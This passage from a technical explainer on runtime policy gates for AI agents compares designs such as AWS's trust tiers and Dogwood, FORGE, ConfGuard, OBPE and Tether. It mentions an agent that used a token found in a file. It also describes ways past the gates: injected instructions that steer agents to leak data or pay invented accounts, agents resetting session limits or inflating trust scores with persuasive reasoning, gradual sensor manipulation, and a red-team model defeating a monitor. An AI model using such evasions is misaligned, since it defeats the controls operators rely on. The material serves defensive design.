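| Halt flag | operations manager | any supervisor or alarm can set it; only the operations manager can clear it | an incident, then the end of the review |
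| Approval | refunds manager | the approval page, after the manager logs in; the gate marks it used | the manager's decision, the refund it covers, or its expiry |
| Running total | finance team | the gate, and the program that receives confirmations from the payment service | an allowed refund, a confirmed failure, or midnight |
| Action history | platform team | the gate's recorder, which can add entries but not edit them | every proposal, result and denial |
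| Data label | whoever owns the data source | the program that imports the data | the arrival of data, or the owner's decision to reclassify it |
| Trust level | team responsible for the agent | a scoring service outside the agent | a sustained record, or a violation |

The agent is not a permitted writer in any row. Its actions can still cause several of these changes, because a system component observes those actions and writes the entry.

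A halt can be a policy instead of a flag in a database. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design with an emergency stop that adds one policy, which makes the gateway in front of the tools deny every call, typically within seconds. Anyone who can edit the policies can lift the stop, so the shop would have to restrict that permission as carefully as it restricts write access to the flag.

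An approval needs to specify what it covers. In one of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, approves a reply to an email, and the monitor then allows the next message whatever it contains. An injected instruction makes the agent send private data first. The monitor allows that message and then denies Alice's reply because the approval has been used. If the approval covers the exact text of her reply, the monitor denies the message with the private data instead. The shop's approvals should likewise specify the order and the amount, because "refunds approved for this customer" would cover a refund the manager never saw.

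Running totals have to count the right events. For example, a total that includes only completed refunds misses those still in progress when several requests arrive together.

#### Trust that an agent earns

An earned trust level is the hardest of these to keep free of the agent's claims, because it summarizes the agent's conduct. In the AWS design, every agent starts in a probation tier, where it can only read and list. A score from 0 to 100, calculated over its last 50 actions, can move it up through three more tiers. The score weights accuracy at 25%, safety, consistency and compliance at 20% each, and efficiency at 15%.

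A weighted average alone would be dangerous, because an agent that scored zero on safety and full marks on everything else would get 80 points and land in the "trusted" tier, which runs from 71 to 90. AWS therefore gives safety its own minimum, and an agent that falls below it immediately drops one tier. Promotion is slower, because an agent has to stay above 76 for the whole window to enter the trusted tier. That threshold is five points above the tier's lower boundary, which stops an agent near the boundary from moving back and forth between tiers.

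The current tier is system-owned state in that it is stored in a database, which the enforcement components read on every call, and the gateway applies it outside the agent's process. But some inputs to the score come from the agent. One check tests whether the agent gave reasons before it acted, and the quality of its reasoning counts towards compliance, which is worth up to 20 points. An agent could therefore gain points, and with them permission to do more, by writing persuasive explanations.

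Other inputs to the score are sounder. AWS compares the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy and doubles the penalty for confident failures. If human operators reject 30% of the agent's proposals, its safety score cannot exceed 70. When one agent delegates to another, the action gets the lowest tier in the chain, so a probationary agent cannot get a higher tier by delegating to a trusted one. A team adopting the design could keep these parts and let the reasoning check lower the score but never raise it. AWS describes the design but gives no test results for it.

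### Rules about a sequence of calls

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example of a rule for single calls, written in the policy language Cedar. Only the user John may process refunds, and each refund must be under $500. The identity comes from the platform and the amount from the call, and the rule has no use for history. John's agent could therefore issue a hundred refunds of $499, or $49,900 in total, and every one would pass. (The rule also contains a small mistake. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", so a gate that enforced the rule would wrongly deny a refund of exactly $500.)

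Harm can also depend on the order of the calls. An agent may look up one customer's account and then transfer money to a different account number that it made up. The lookup is harmless and the transfer has the right form, so a gate has to compare the two calls to detect the problem.

For rules like these, AWS released a second language, Dogwood, which extends Cedar. As AWS's *Temporal policies* describes, the policy engine records the events of a session and checks each new request against them, so neither the agent nor the tools have to keep track of them. When the engine authorizes a call, it records a request event. If the call succeeds, the engine records a response event with the tool's output. If the engine denies the call or the tool fails, it records an error event.

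AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* works through examples for an agent that can transfer money. Here are six of them, with what the engine looks for before it allows the action:

| Purpose of the rule | What the session's history must show |
|---|---|
| Prevent invented account numbers | a balance lookup in the last hour returned the account that would now receive the money |
| Prevent reliance on old data | the required earlier step finished in the last five minutes |
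| Use each approval once | an approval finished in the last hour, and no transfer has finished since |
| Cap spending | transfers over the last five minutes, including this one, add up to less than 3,000 |
| Impose a pause | no transfer finished in the last minute |
| Stop after a denial | the engine denied no balance lookup in the last three minutes |

The rule that imposes a pause has to count responses. If it counted requests, it would block every transfer forever, because each new request would match itself. The rule about invented account numbers can fail if an attacker has an account at the same bank, because injected text can tell the agent to look that account up first and then pay into it.

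A gate that checks for approval also needs to read a value the agent can't write. One of AWS's examples permits a sale of shares if an approval tool returned "approved" within the last hour for the same stock and number of shares. The rule reads "approved" from the tool's output. If it read the input instead, any agent with access to the tool could approve its own sale. The output is reliable only if the tool gets its answer from a person with the authority to approve.

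These rules also cannot require approval from two different people. AWS notes that they count matching events, not distinct people, so one manager clicking twice would satisfy a rule requiring two approvals. A shop that wants two managers to approve large refunds needs an approval service that enforces this itself.

#### The session is part of the state

The history in these rules covers one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A caller that starts a new session has an empty history, so the count toward a limit of three transfers in five minutes restarts at zero. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. Although the engine records events accurately, an agent that can choose the identifier can reset its own spending total.

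The shop's daily limit should therefore apply to a single total for each shop and date, shared across all sessions. If the limit used session history instead, the application around the agent would have to issue the session identifiers and reject any that the agent proposed. Operators could also clear the history by accident, because according to AWS, adding or changing a temporal policy ends the open sessions and new ones start empty. AWS also limits conditions to the past 24 hours of history, which rules out a monthly cap.

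Stateful rules have other drawbacks. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that evaluation can take longer as the event log grows. Cedar's tools for mathematically analysing a set of policies do not work on conditions about history, so AWS kept Dogwood separate from Cedar. Anyone who runs the open-source version also has to build a trustworthy log, with reliable timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and keep each customer's history separate.

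### Rules about what influenced an action

A list of earlier events does not show which ones affected the present action. An agent might read a confidential file in the morning and send an unrelated public notice in the afternoon. A rule that blocks all messages after any confidential read would block the notice too.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe how their system FORGE handles this. It records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with links from each event to the later events that may depend on it. The policies are in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. Rewritten as formulas, a rule against leaking data looks like this:

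$$\text{tainted}(e) \leftarrow \text{untrusted}(e)$$
$$\text{tainted}(e) \leftarrow \text{depends}(e, e') \wedge \text{tainted}(e')$$
$$\text{deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{external}(a) \wedge \text{tainted}(a) \wedge \text{secret}(a)$$

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or if it depends on anything tainted. The second rule is recursive, so taint can pass through any number of steps. Two similar rules spread the label "secret" from sensitive files. The last rule denies an action that sends something outside the organization if both labels have reached the action.

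Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document that contains an instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads the document, then an internal file, and then tries to email an outside address. FORGE finds that the email depends on both files and denies it. An email that depended only on the supplier's document would pass this rule. The agent can't declare its own email harmless, because the labels come from the files, and the links between the email and the files come from code that monitors the agent as it runs.

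FORGE waits to decide until the graph includes everything the action could depend on. It then combines the graph, the identity from validated credentials, and facts about the action. A "deny" overrides an "allow", and a default applies if the rules produce neither. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests on customer-service tasks, this took a median of less than a millisecond.

Nobody can see which earlier messages influenced a model's output, so FORGE assumes that every message in the model's history did. Palumbo and colleagues accept that this can create unnecessary links, which can block harmless actions, because a missing link can hide a real leak. They tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with injected instructions, starting from a defence that repeats the user's request in the prompt. Adding FORGE cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also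 cut the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a stricter policy for controlling information flow, security was similar but agents completed only 33.2% of those tasks.

In other tests, FORGE did not reduce task success. In a simulated medical system, agents with only prompt instructions accessed a drug database without authorization 40 times in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made no unauthorized accesses and still got every answer right. The average success rate with FORGE rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline customer-service tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

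The retail customer-service rules depend on each order's original payment method, which is recorded in the shop's system. Some of the airline rules depend on what the customer says in the conversation, including whether he asked for baggage and why he wants to cancel. The customer is the right authority on whether he wants to take a suitcase, but not on whether he qualifies for a free cancellation, because he benefits if the answer is yes. A gate that reads his stated reason relies on the customer's claim instead of the agent's. That may be acceptable for a small fee, but for a large refund the airline would want its own record that the flight was cancelled or the passenger was ill.

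FORGE's guarantee depends on complete mediation and on facts that accurately describe what happened. All the state listed in the ownership table above must be accurate too, because a Datalog engine applies its rules to a false approval just as it would to a real one.

### Arguments that describe the world

Some arguments make factual claims, unlike the £80 in a refund call. For example, an agent might give "goods arrived damaged" as the reason for the refund. The gate should either ignore that field or check it against a record.

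*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) builds such a comparison for industrial maintenance. An agent reads sensor data from a machine, looks up procedures in manuals and issues work orders. It might report that a healthy machine has three operating cycles left and order maintenance that wastes money. A gate that checks only permissions would allow the order, because the agent may use that tool and the number came from a permitted source.

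ConfGuard works out the machine's remaining life separately. A prediction model outside the agent reads the sensors and produces a range. For the engines in the main test, a fixed rule turns that range into a decision:

- If the top of the range is below 25 cycles, the engine needs maintenance now.
- If the bottom is above 60 cycles, it needs no action.
- In all other cases, someone should inspect it.

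ConfGuard compares this decision with the agent's and rejects the call if they differ. After a rejection, the agent gets one more try before the case goes to a person.

Comparing only the numbers would miss cases where the agent reports them correctly but proposes the wrong action. In one example, the range is 42.1 to 97.9 cycles, and a planted service bulletin has persuaded the agent to order immediate maintenance. The agent truthfully reports 70 remaining cycles, which is inside the range, so a check on the number passes. ConfGuard rejects the order because the fixed rule calls for an inspection. Similarly, an agent in the shop could correctly report that the goods cost £80 and have not come back, and still propose a full refund. To catch this, the gate has to derive the permitted refund from the return record as well as confirm the price.

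Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft-engine data with the model Qwen3-14B. Of the text injections aimed at the maintenance decision, 29% succeeded with only a defensive prompt and 0% with ConfGuard. The researchers point out that the zero follows from the design, since they count an attack as successful only if it changes the decision, and ConfGuard rejects every changed decision. ConfGuard did little to stop injections that left the decision alone and altered something else, such as a part number. Of those, 16% succeeded, compared with 18% for the prompt alone. A second monitor that tracked where each argument came from reduced this to zero.

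The check on decisions relies on untampered sensor data. When the researchers manipulated that data, the check made matters worse. The false readings implied that healthy engines needed urgent maintenance, but in about a third of cases the agent cautiously chose an inspection instead. The check rejected those inspections because they did not match the false range, and the agent then ordered the maintenance. Harmful orders rose from 54% with the prompt alone to 88% with the check.

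ConfGuard therefore tests the sensor data first. An engine's remaining life cannot go up, and it cannot fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. If a new prediction differs too much from what the engine's accepted history implies, ConfGuard sends the case to a person. With both checks in place, harmful orders under the sensor attack fell to 12%, but ConfGuard also sent 8% of the cases without an attack to a person.

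The accepted history is system-owned state. No agent can write to it, and a prediction enters only after passing the check. An attacker who controls the sensors can still shape it. With a single step within the limits, the attacker could trigger a false alarm at 4.6% of the points where the engine was healthy. By moving the readings gradually, so that ConfGuard accepted each one and measured the next against it, the attacker reached 63.8%. The shop would have the same problem if its gate compared refunds with the average of recent ones, because a series of slightly larger refunds would raise the average. A stricter threshold slows the attack, but Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that only a reference the attacker cannot shape would stop it.

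## Placing the gate at the tool call or at the operating system

Even with accurate records, a gate can't check an action that never reaches it, so a builder also has to decide where to put the gate. One option is the tool boundary, between the agent's tool calls and the services that carry them out, where each request arrives as a named operation with arguments. The other is the operating system, where the gate monitors what programs do to files and the network, regardless of which tool or script started them.

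### One refund at the tool boundary

Millstone and colleagues call their design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, or OBPE. "Out of band" means that the policy and the agent's identity travel through channels the agent cannot write to. In a gate built this way, the shop's £80 refund would go through up to six steps:

1. A proxy intercepts the call. The agent has no other route to the payment service.
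2. The platform attaches the agent's registered identity, and the proxy uses it to select the policy for that agent.
3. A connector, which is code written for one particular service, translates the call into typed fields: a refund, for this order, of £80.
4. The gate loads the system-owned state, which shows a total of £960, no approval and no halt.
5. The gate evaluates the policy and decides to allow, hold or deny the call.
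6. If the decision is "allow", the proxy adds the payment credential and sends the request.

This refund fails the evaluation because it would exceed the daily limit. Under OBPE, the agent learns only that the call failed, not which rule applied.

The translation is easy to get wrong without noticing. If the payment service accepts a currency and an amount, but the connector passes only the amount to the gate, the gate would add 80 euros to a total in pounds. Millstone and colleagues therefore require the connector to expose every field that a policy may need and to deny any call it cannot translate fully. Tools hidden from the agent's list still need a check, because the agent may be able to call them anyway.

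Responses are harder to translate than requests. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that had no way to declare the structure of a tool's output until mid-2025. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared an output structure. For the rest, somebody has to write a description of the output and keep it accurate as the service changes.

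### A credential the agent never holds

A gate in front of a database tool would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which used an access token it found in a file. The builder can prevent this by keeping credentials off the agent's machine.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for agents in healthcare. An audit of the existing agents had found credentials scattered through start-up scripts, project settings and configuration files that any user could read. The new design moves them all into a sidecar, a separate container that runs next to the agent's. The agent sends its request to the sidecar without a key, and the sidecar adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. The sidecar also limits the frequency, size and destinations of the agent's requests.

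An attacker who takes over the agent can still send any request the sidecar accepts, but can't take the key and use it elsewhere. Keeping the key in the sidecar therefore forces requests through the gate, but doesn't determine which ones should be allowed. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of one such product, in which the agent's code named a connector and completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable secret. The test used only read requests in the researchers' own account, and the paper lists authorization of individual actions among the remaining risks.

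Narrower credentials leave the same gap. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an ordinary permission such as "email.send" does not specify the task, the recipient or what the message may contain. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) combines control of credentials with a decision about each action. Agents hold no standing credentials for changing infrastructure. A broker holds them and executes a change only after verifying a certificate for that change.

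### The owner sets the ceiling

The people responsible for the data and the people who build the agent usually both have views on what the agent may do. OBPE gives each group its own policy. The data owner's policy sets the limit on what agents may do, and only this policy can make a call eligible to go ahead. The agent's policy can then tighten that limit for one registered agent.

In the shop, the finance team might allow refunds of up to £200 each. The team that builds the night-time agent could lower its limit to £50. If the agent's team typed £500 by mistake, the limit would still be £200.

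The gate combines the two policies by taking the stricter result at each stage, much like the tighten-only rule for agent claims. Millstone and colleagues work through a request to list issues. The owner's policy allows a query *q*, returns at most *n* records and shows the set of fields $F_S$. The agent's policy adds a condition *t* that restricts the list to the agent's own team, a cap of 100 records and its own set of fields $F_A$. The combination is:

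$$(q,\; n,\; F_S) \;\longrightarrow\; (q \wedge t,\; \min(n, 100),\; F_S \cap F_A)$$

Combining policies can only shrink each part. An extra condition cannot admit more records, the minimum of two numbers cannot exceed either one, and an intersection contains only fields that both policies show. The order in which the gate reads the rules does not affect the result of any of these operations. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties for the whole design.

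The proofs depend on conditions that a deployment can fail to meet. If the agent could drop its identity, the gate would find no agent policy, and the agent would have all the access the owner permits. A new "permit" rule in the owner's policy can widen access, because that policy is meant to grant access.

Removing a forbidden field from an update to stored data narrows the update only if the backend leaves missing fields unchanged. If the backend resets missing fields to a default, the gate causes a change that nobody proposed. OBPE therefore removes a field only where the connector declares the omission safe, and otherwise denies the update.

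### Filtering what comes back

OBPE also controls the backend's response, because anything the agent reads can affect its next action and may reappear in its answer. For example, an agent that summarizes support tickets needs the tickets but not the password somebody pasted into one of them.

OBPE first removes records the agent may not see, then removes fields from the remaining records, and then masks sensitive text in the fields that are left. Finally, it cleans up the rest of the response, including counts and error messages. If it removed fields before records, a rule such as "show only tickets assigned to this team" could lose the field it depends on. Removing a whole field reliably keeps its value out of that response. Searching free text for things that look like passwords is less reliable, and Millstone and colleagues describe it as best effort.

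They tested these layers on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding them one at a time. With controls on calls and records alone, 46.7% of runs had no security failure. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, masking whole fields and guarding updates raised it to 88.6%, and masking inside the text raised it to 100%. More than half of the protection in this test therefore came from controls that a simple allow-or-deny gate lacks.

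### What 3,621 trials measured

The full evaluation used 71 tasks on imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems in which companies track issues and requests. Millstone and colleagues combined four models with different forms of protection to make 17 set-ups, and ran every task three times in each, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between agents prompted with six data-handling rules and the same agents with OBPE added.

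A trial counted as a trace failure if the logs showed protected data entering the model's context, an exact protected value in the final answer, or a forbidden change in the backend. A model judged whether the agent had done the task. A trial was "safe and useful" if the agent did the permitted work without a trace failure or any disclosure that the judge found.

| Outcome across the four models | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
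|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change in the backend | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules cut exact disclosures in answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but the agents read almost as much protected data as before and still made most of the forbidden changes. Checking the final answer doesn't prevent these actions either. When a second model reviewed Sonnet's messages instead, 58.6% of trials still had a trace failure, because the reviewer saw each message only after the tools had run. The review also needed 930 extra model calls, while OBPE needed none.

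The drop from 57.6% to 0.2% exaggerates the likely effect, because some of the tasks are variations on the same scenario. One group of related tasks contains 12 of the 71, while 23 groups contain a single task. When every group counts equally, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and raised safe and useful completion by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). The gain in completion was 19.1 points with a second judge. Both judges were language models, and no person checked their judgments.

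Task fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because the policy required the gate to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two, and the agents fulfilled none of these. They fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the gate altered a request or response, and 90.0% of the five that passed unchanged. Five tasks are far too few to show how often such a gate would obstruct ordinary work, so a company considering one would need to measure that on its own traffic.

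Trace failures were also rare with OBPE when another model pressured the agent for up to 15 turns, rephrasing its requests after each reply. They occurred in 2 of 227 completed runs with OBPE, compared with 173 of 231 with prompt rules alone.

The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version of OBPE in production than the one they tested. The tested version can hold a call but cannot resume it after an approval. The researchers also disclose a fault in the imitation backend's search function that affected 116 trials in the main comparison. Without those trials, the reduction is 40.5 points instead of 41.2.

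### Leaks through permitted data

In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent's answer contained an exact protected email address that had never reached the model. The agents had worked it out from a person's name and the organization's usual address format, both of which the policy let them see.

In a different trial, the gate removed a hidden field from the response, but the agent still filtered records by that field, and the number of matches revealed something about its contents.

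Ruling out such leaks would require noninterference, a stronger property under which hidden data does not affect anything the agent can observe. Millstone and colleagues do not claim this property. They suggest making counts less precise, setting minimum group sizes and limiting repeated queries, but they tested none of these measures. The shop's refund limit does not depend on noninterference, because it only has to stop payments, not keep data secret.

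### What a tool call does not reveal

The gate could judge the £80 refund because the refund tool does one known thing. Coding agents usually have a tool that runs any command, and a call to it might contain only an instruction to run a script called "tidy.py". The call's effects depend on the script's contents, the files it finds and the other programs it starts. Even a gate that read the script beforehand could not always predict those effects.

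*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project that requires tests before anyone commits a change to the code. A gate on tool calls misses a commit made by a script that the agent wrote earlier. A gate in the operating system can catch it, because a program normally has to make system calls, which are requests to the system's core (the kernel), to open a file, start another program or use the network.

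How many real rules could a gate enforce there? Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for agents and found 1,361 rules. They sorted the rules by what a checker would have to observe:

| What the checker needs | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | prefer one way of declaring variables |
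| One event | 29% | never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | run all the tests before committing |

ActPlane can enforce the last two kinds, or about 45% of the rules. Many of these rules are vague without knowledge of the project. For example, "all the tests" has to become a particular command. ActPlane lets the agent write that part, but the agent can only add restrictions to the rules that were in force before it started. Zheng and colleagues intend the agent's rules to help a cooperative agent and do not rely on them for safety.

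A gate in the operating system can observe more of an agent's activity, but it has less information about what each action means. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, points out that the kernel sees a program connect to an address and write some bytes, but not that it is sending an email. If the connection is encrypted, the gate cannot read the bytes either. Even simple permissions to "read" or "write" a file have to be converted into checks on individual system calls. *ClawLess* (2026) uses a compiler to do this, and some of the calls need different permissions depending on their arguments.

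### Running a command in a disposable copy

A gate can't reliably predict the effects of an arbitrary command from its text, but running the command to find out may do the damage the gate is meant to prevent. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Google DeepMind, runs the command where its effects are not yet final.

Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, where the command can read the real files but its changes go into a scratch area. While the command runs, Tether records its system calls and holds each outgoing network request at a proxy. From these records, Tether infers a sequence of abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one". There are eleven kinds of abstract action, and the policy refers only to them.

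The policy engine checks each action and updates its record of which files contain sensitive data. If every action passes, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards the scratch area. A command may need a reply to a network request before it can finish, so the proxy allows or denies each request based on the actions so far. A later denial cannot undo a request the proxy has already forwarded.

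#### The same upload, allowed and then denied

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may read a company's server inventory but must not send it outside. It may send a harmless status report to GitHub, a service for sharing code. The inventory starts with the label "Sensitive" and the report with the label "Public". The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Label on the report beforehand | Decision | Label on the report afterwards |
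|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report to GitHub | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report to GitHub | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The two uploads are identical, down to the last character. A gate that looked only at the command would have to treat them alike, and so would one that looked only at the file's name and the destination. Tether can distinguish them because the copy changed the label, and the label is system-owned state. The rule itself is short. Here $\sigma(f)$ is the label on file *f*, and $\sqsubseteq$ means "is no more restricted than":

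$$\text{allow upload}(f) \iff \sigma(f) \sqsubseteq \text{Public}$$

If the agent had copied the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report, the label would have followed both copies. Dogwood, the AWS language for rules about past events, has no labels on files and needs a separate pattern for each length of chain. With *m* kinds of action that can copy data, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes

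$$m + m^2 + \dots + m^k$$

patterns. For three kinds of action and three copies, that is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. A simpler Dogwood rule could block every upload of a file written after someone read the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports. A label also outlasts Dogwood's 24-hour window.

#### How labels spread

Tether's labels have two parts. One gives the confidentiality level, which runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. The other marks the data as Trusted or Untrusted. When data from two sources mixes, the result takes the more restrictive value for each part, an operation written $\sqcup$. For example, mixing a Secret, Trusted file with a Public, Untrusted web page produces data labeled Secret and Untrusted.

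Besides the labels on files, Tether keeps a label *T* for the agent's context. Leaving out some details about folders, three of the update rules are:

$$\text{read } f: \quad T \leftarrow T \sqcup \sigma(f)$$
$$\text{write } f: \quad \sigma(f) \leftarrow \sigma(f) \sqcup T$$
$$\text{copy } f \text{ to } g: \quad \sigma(g) \leftarrow \sigma(f)$$

If the agent reads the inventory into its context, *T* becomes Sensitive, and so does everything the agent writes afterward. If it copies the file without displaying the contents, *T* doesn't change and the agent can continue with public work.

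This distinction matters because labels tend to accumulate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. A model makes this worse by combining all its sources in one context. The unnecessary links in FORGE have the same cause. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes another way to limit the problem: the planning model handles untrusted data only as named variables, without seeing the contents.

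Tether can't track data inside a program, so if a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats the write as a copy, even if the content is unrelated. This rule errs towards caution and causes some false alarms.

### Deny-overrides and the proofs in Lean

Several rules may apply to the same action and conflict. Like FORGE, Tether resolves this with a convention called deny-overrides, in which one "deny" outweighs any number of "allows" and a default applies if no rule matches.

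Suppose one rule allows uploads to GitHub and another denies uploads of sensitive files. Tether denies a sensitive upload to GitHub, no matter how many other rules allow it. The drawback is that making an exception requires editing the rule that denies the upload, because adding a new rule can't override it.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and proved four properties of it:

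- Adding rules to a policy never reverses a denial by one of its existing rules.
- If a policy requires another policy, nothing can override a denial by the required one.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

These hold for every policy, including bad ones, so the researchers also proved seven statements about the policy they tested. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if there was none at the start. The proof uses induction to cover runs of any length, showing that the statement is true at the start and that no permitted action can make it false. A language model helps write such proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

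The tested policy has 24 rules and allows any action that none of them covers. This departs from the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The proofs show that the seven statements still hold, but they don't protect against dangers that those statements don't cover.

They also start from the abstract actions rather than from what the program did. If the tracer misses a copy, the report keeps its Public label, and the engine applies its rules correctly to the wrong label and allows an upload that it should have denied. Sistla and colleagues looked for such errors by fuzzing (testing with many generated inputs). They generated chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew, carried out each one through randomly chosen system mechanisms, and compared Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones.

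They also had a model try to defeat Tether on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed the gaps it found. The policy engine already had proofs behind it when the model was succeeding 40% of the time, so the tracing deserves at least as much suspicion as the rules. The 0% result is encouraging, but it covers only ten tasks and followed repairs prompted by the same kind of test, so gaps may remain.

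### 100% of which attacks?

For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent only did its assigned software or administration task, and in others it also pursued a harmful goal. The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a model reviews commands. Auto Mode ran once with its own rules and once with Tether's policy in its instructions.

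| Benchmark and monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena, Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena, Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
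| LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether was clearly better on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two attacks and blocked about a third as many harmless runs as Tether did, so the choice there depends on how much those two attacks matter.

Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were edits to protected system files that the task had not asked for, and 7 were requests to hosts the task did not mention. A cautious operator might want to block those anyway. The other 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files, whether or not the agent used the contents.

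The table includes only runs that Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that they could not replay in full, along with three kinds of activity that Tether does not follow:

- Some programs keep running in the background after the command has finished, when the tracing has stopped.
- In a database, Tether cannot tell which data moved where.
- Some harm is visible only in the content, such as a malicious change to code that the agent has permission to edit.

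The researchers estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs need a judgement about content, which no monitor of this kind can make. They also tried a stricter policy that blocks all background programs and databases. It would intercept another 36.3% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena. The false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0% do not include the legitimate work this policy would stop, such as work that uses databases.

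The 100% is therefore a rate among attacks that Tether can model. If *s* is the share of all attacks in that group and *r* the detection rate for the rest, the overall rate is

$$s \times 100\% + (1 - s) \times r$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks with 70 in scope, Tether would catch between 70 and 100. The published figures don't determine *r*.

How the researchers developed the policy also favours Tether. They ran it on benchmark traces and revised it repeatedly until it satisfied the seven statements without blocking too much harmless work. They set each task's labels without using the harmful goals, but the results still come from the same benchmarks they used to refine the rules. New tasks could produce more false alarms.

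Even a rate of 4.7%, the average over both benchmarks, is high when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were harmful and Tether caught it, Tether would also block about 47 harmless runs, so only one in about 48 blocked runs would be a real attack.

### Coverage, meaning and cost

| | At the tool boundary, as in OBPE | At the operating system, as in Tether or ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | calls that pass through the proxy | effects of any program the agent starts, where the system can trace them |
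| Meaning | the operation, the order, the amount | files, programs and addresses; the content of a request only if a proxy can decrypt it |
| Work to set up | a connector for each service | labels for files and hosts, and a policy that fits each task |
| Running cost | no extra model calls; Millstone and colleagues did not establish the delay | 1.9% to 8.4% for ActPlane; noticeably slow for Tether's prototype |
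| What can quietly go wrong | the connector misdescribes a call | the tracer misses a flow of data |

Tether is slow mostly because of the tool it uses to trace system calls, and Sistla and colleagues expect a faster tool to help. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) report in *KAIROS* that a gate at the edge of a virtual machine takes about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, both short compared with the time a model takes to respond.

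The gate on the shop agent's refunds needs to be at the tool call. At the operating system, refunds of £80 and £8,000 are both encrypted messages to the same payment service, so a rule about approvals has no amount to check. If the agent can also run commands, it could bypass a gate at the tool call. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* recommends kernel checks as a backstop to a gate that can interpret the actions. For the shop, the backstop could be a single rule stopping every program on the agent's machine from connecting to the payment service. All refunds then have to pass through the proxy, where the gate can read the amount.

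## Keeping a decision valid until the action takes effect

A well-placed gate with accurate records can still let the shop exceed its limit. Suppose the day's refund total is £960, and two customers, Ana and Ben, each ask for £30 at almost the same moment. A different copy of the agent handles each request.

| Step | Ana's refund | Ben's refund | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the gate reads £960 | | £960 |
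| 2 | | the gate reads £960 | £960 |
| 3 | £990 is within the limit, so it allows the refund | | £960 |
| 4 | | £990 is within the limit, so it allows the refund | £960 |
| 5 | the payment goes out | | £990 |
| 6 | | the payment goes out | £1,020 |

Both decisions were correct for the total the gate had read, but by step 6 that total was out of date. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization, where the system acts on an "allow" after the facts that justified it have changed. This can happen without an attacker or a false claim from either agent.

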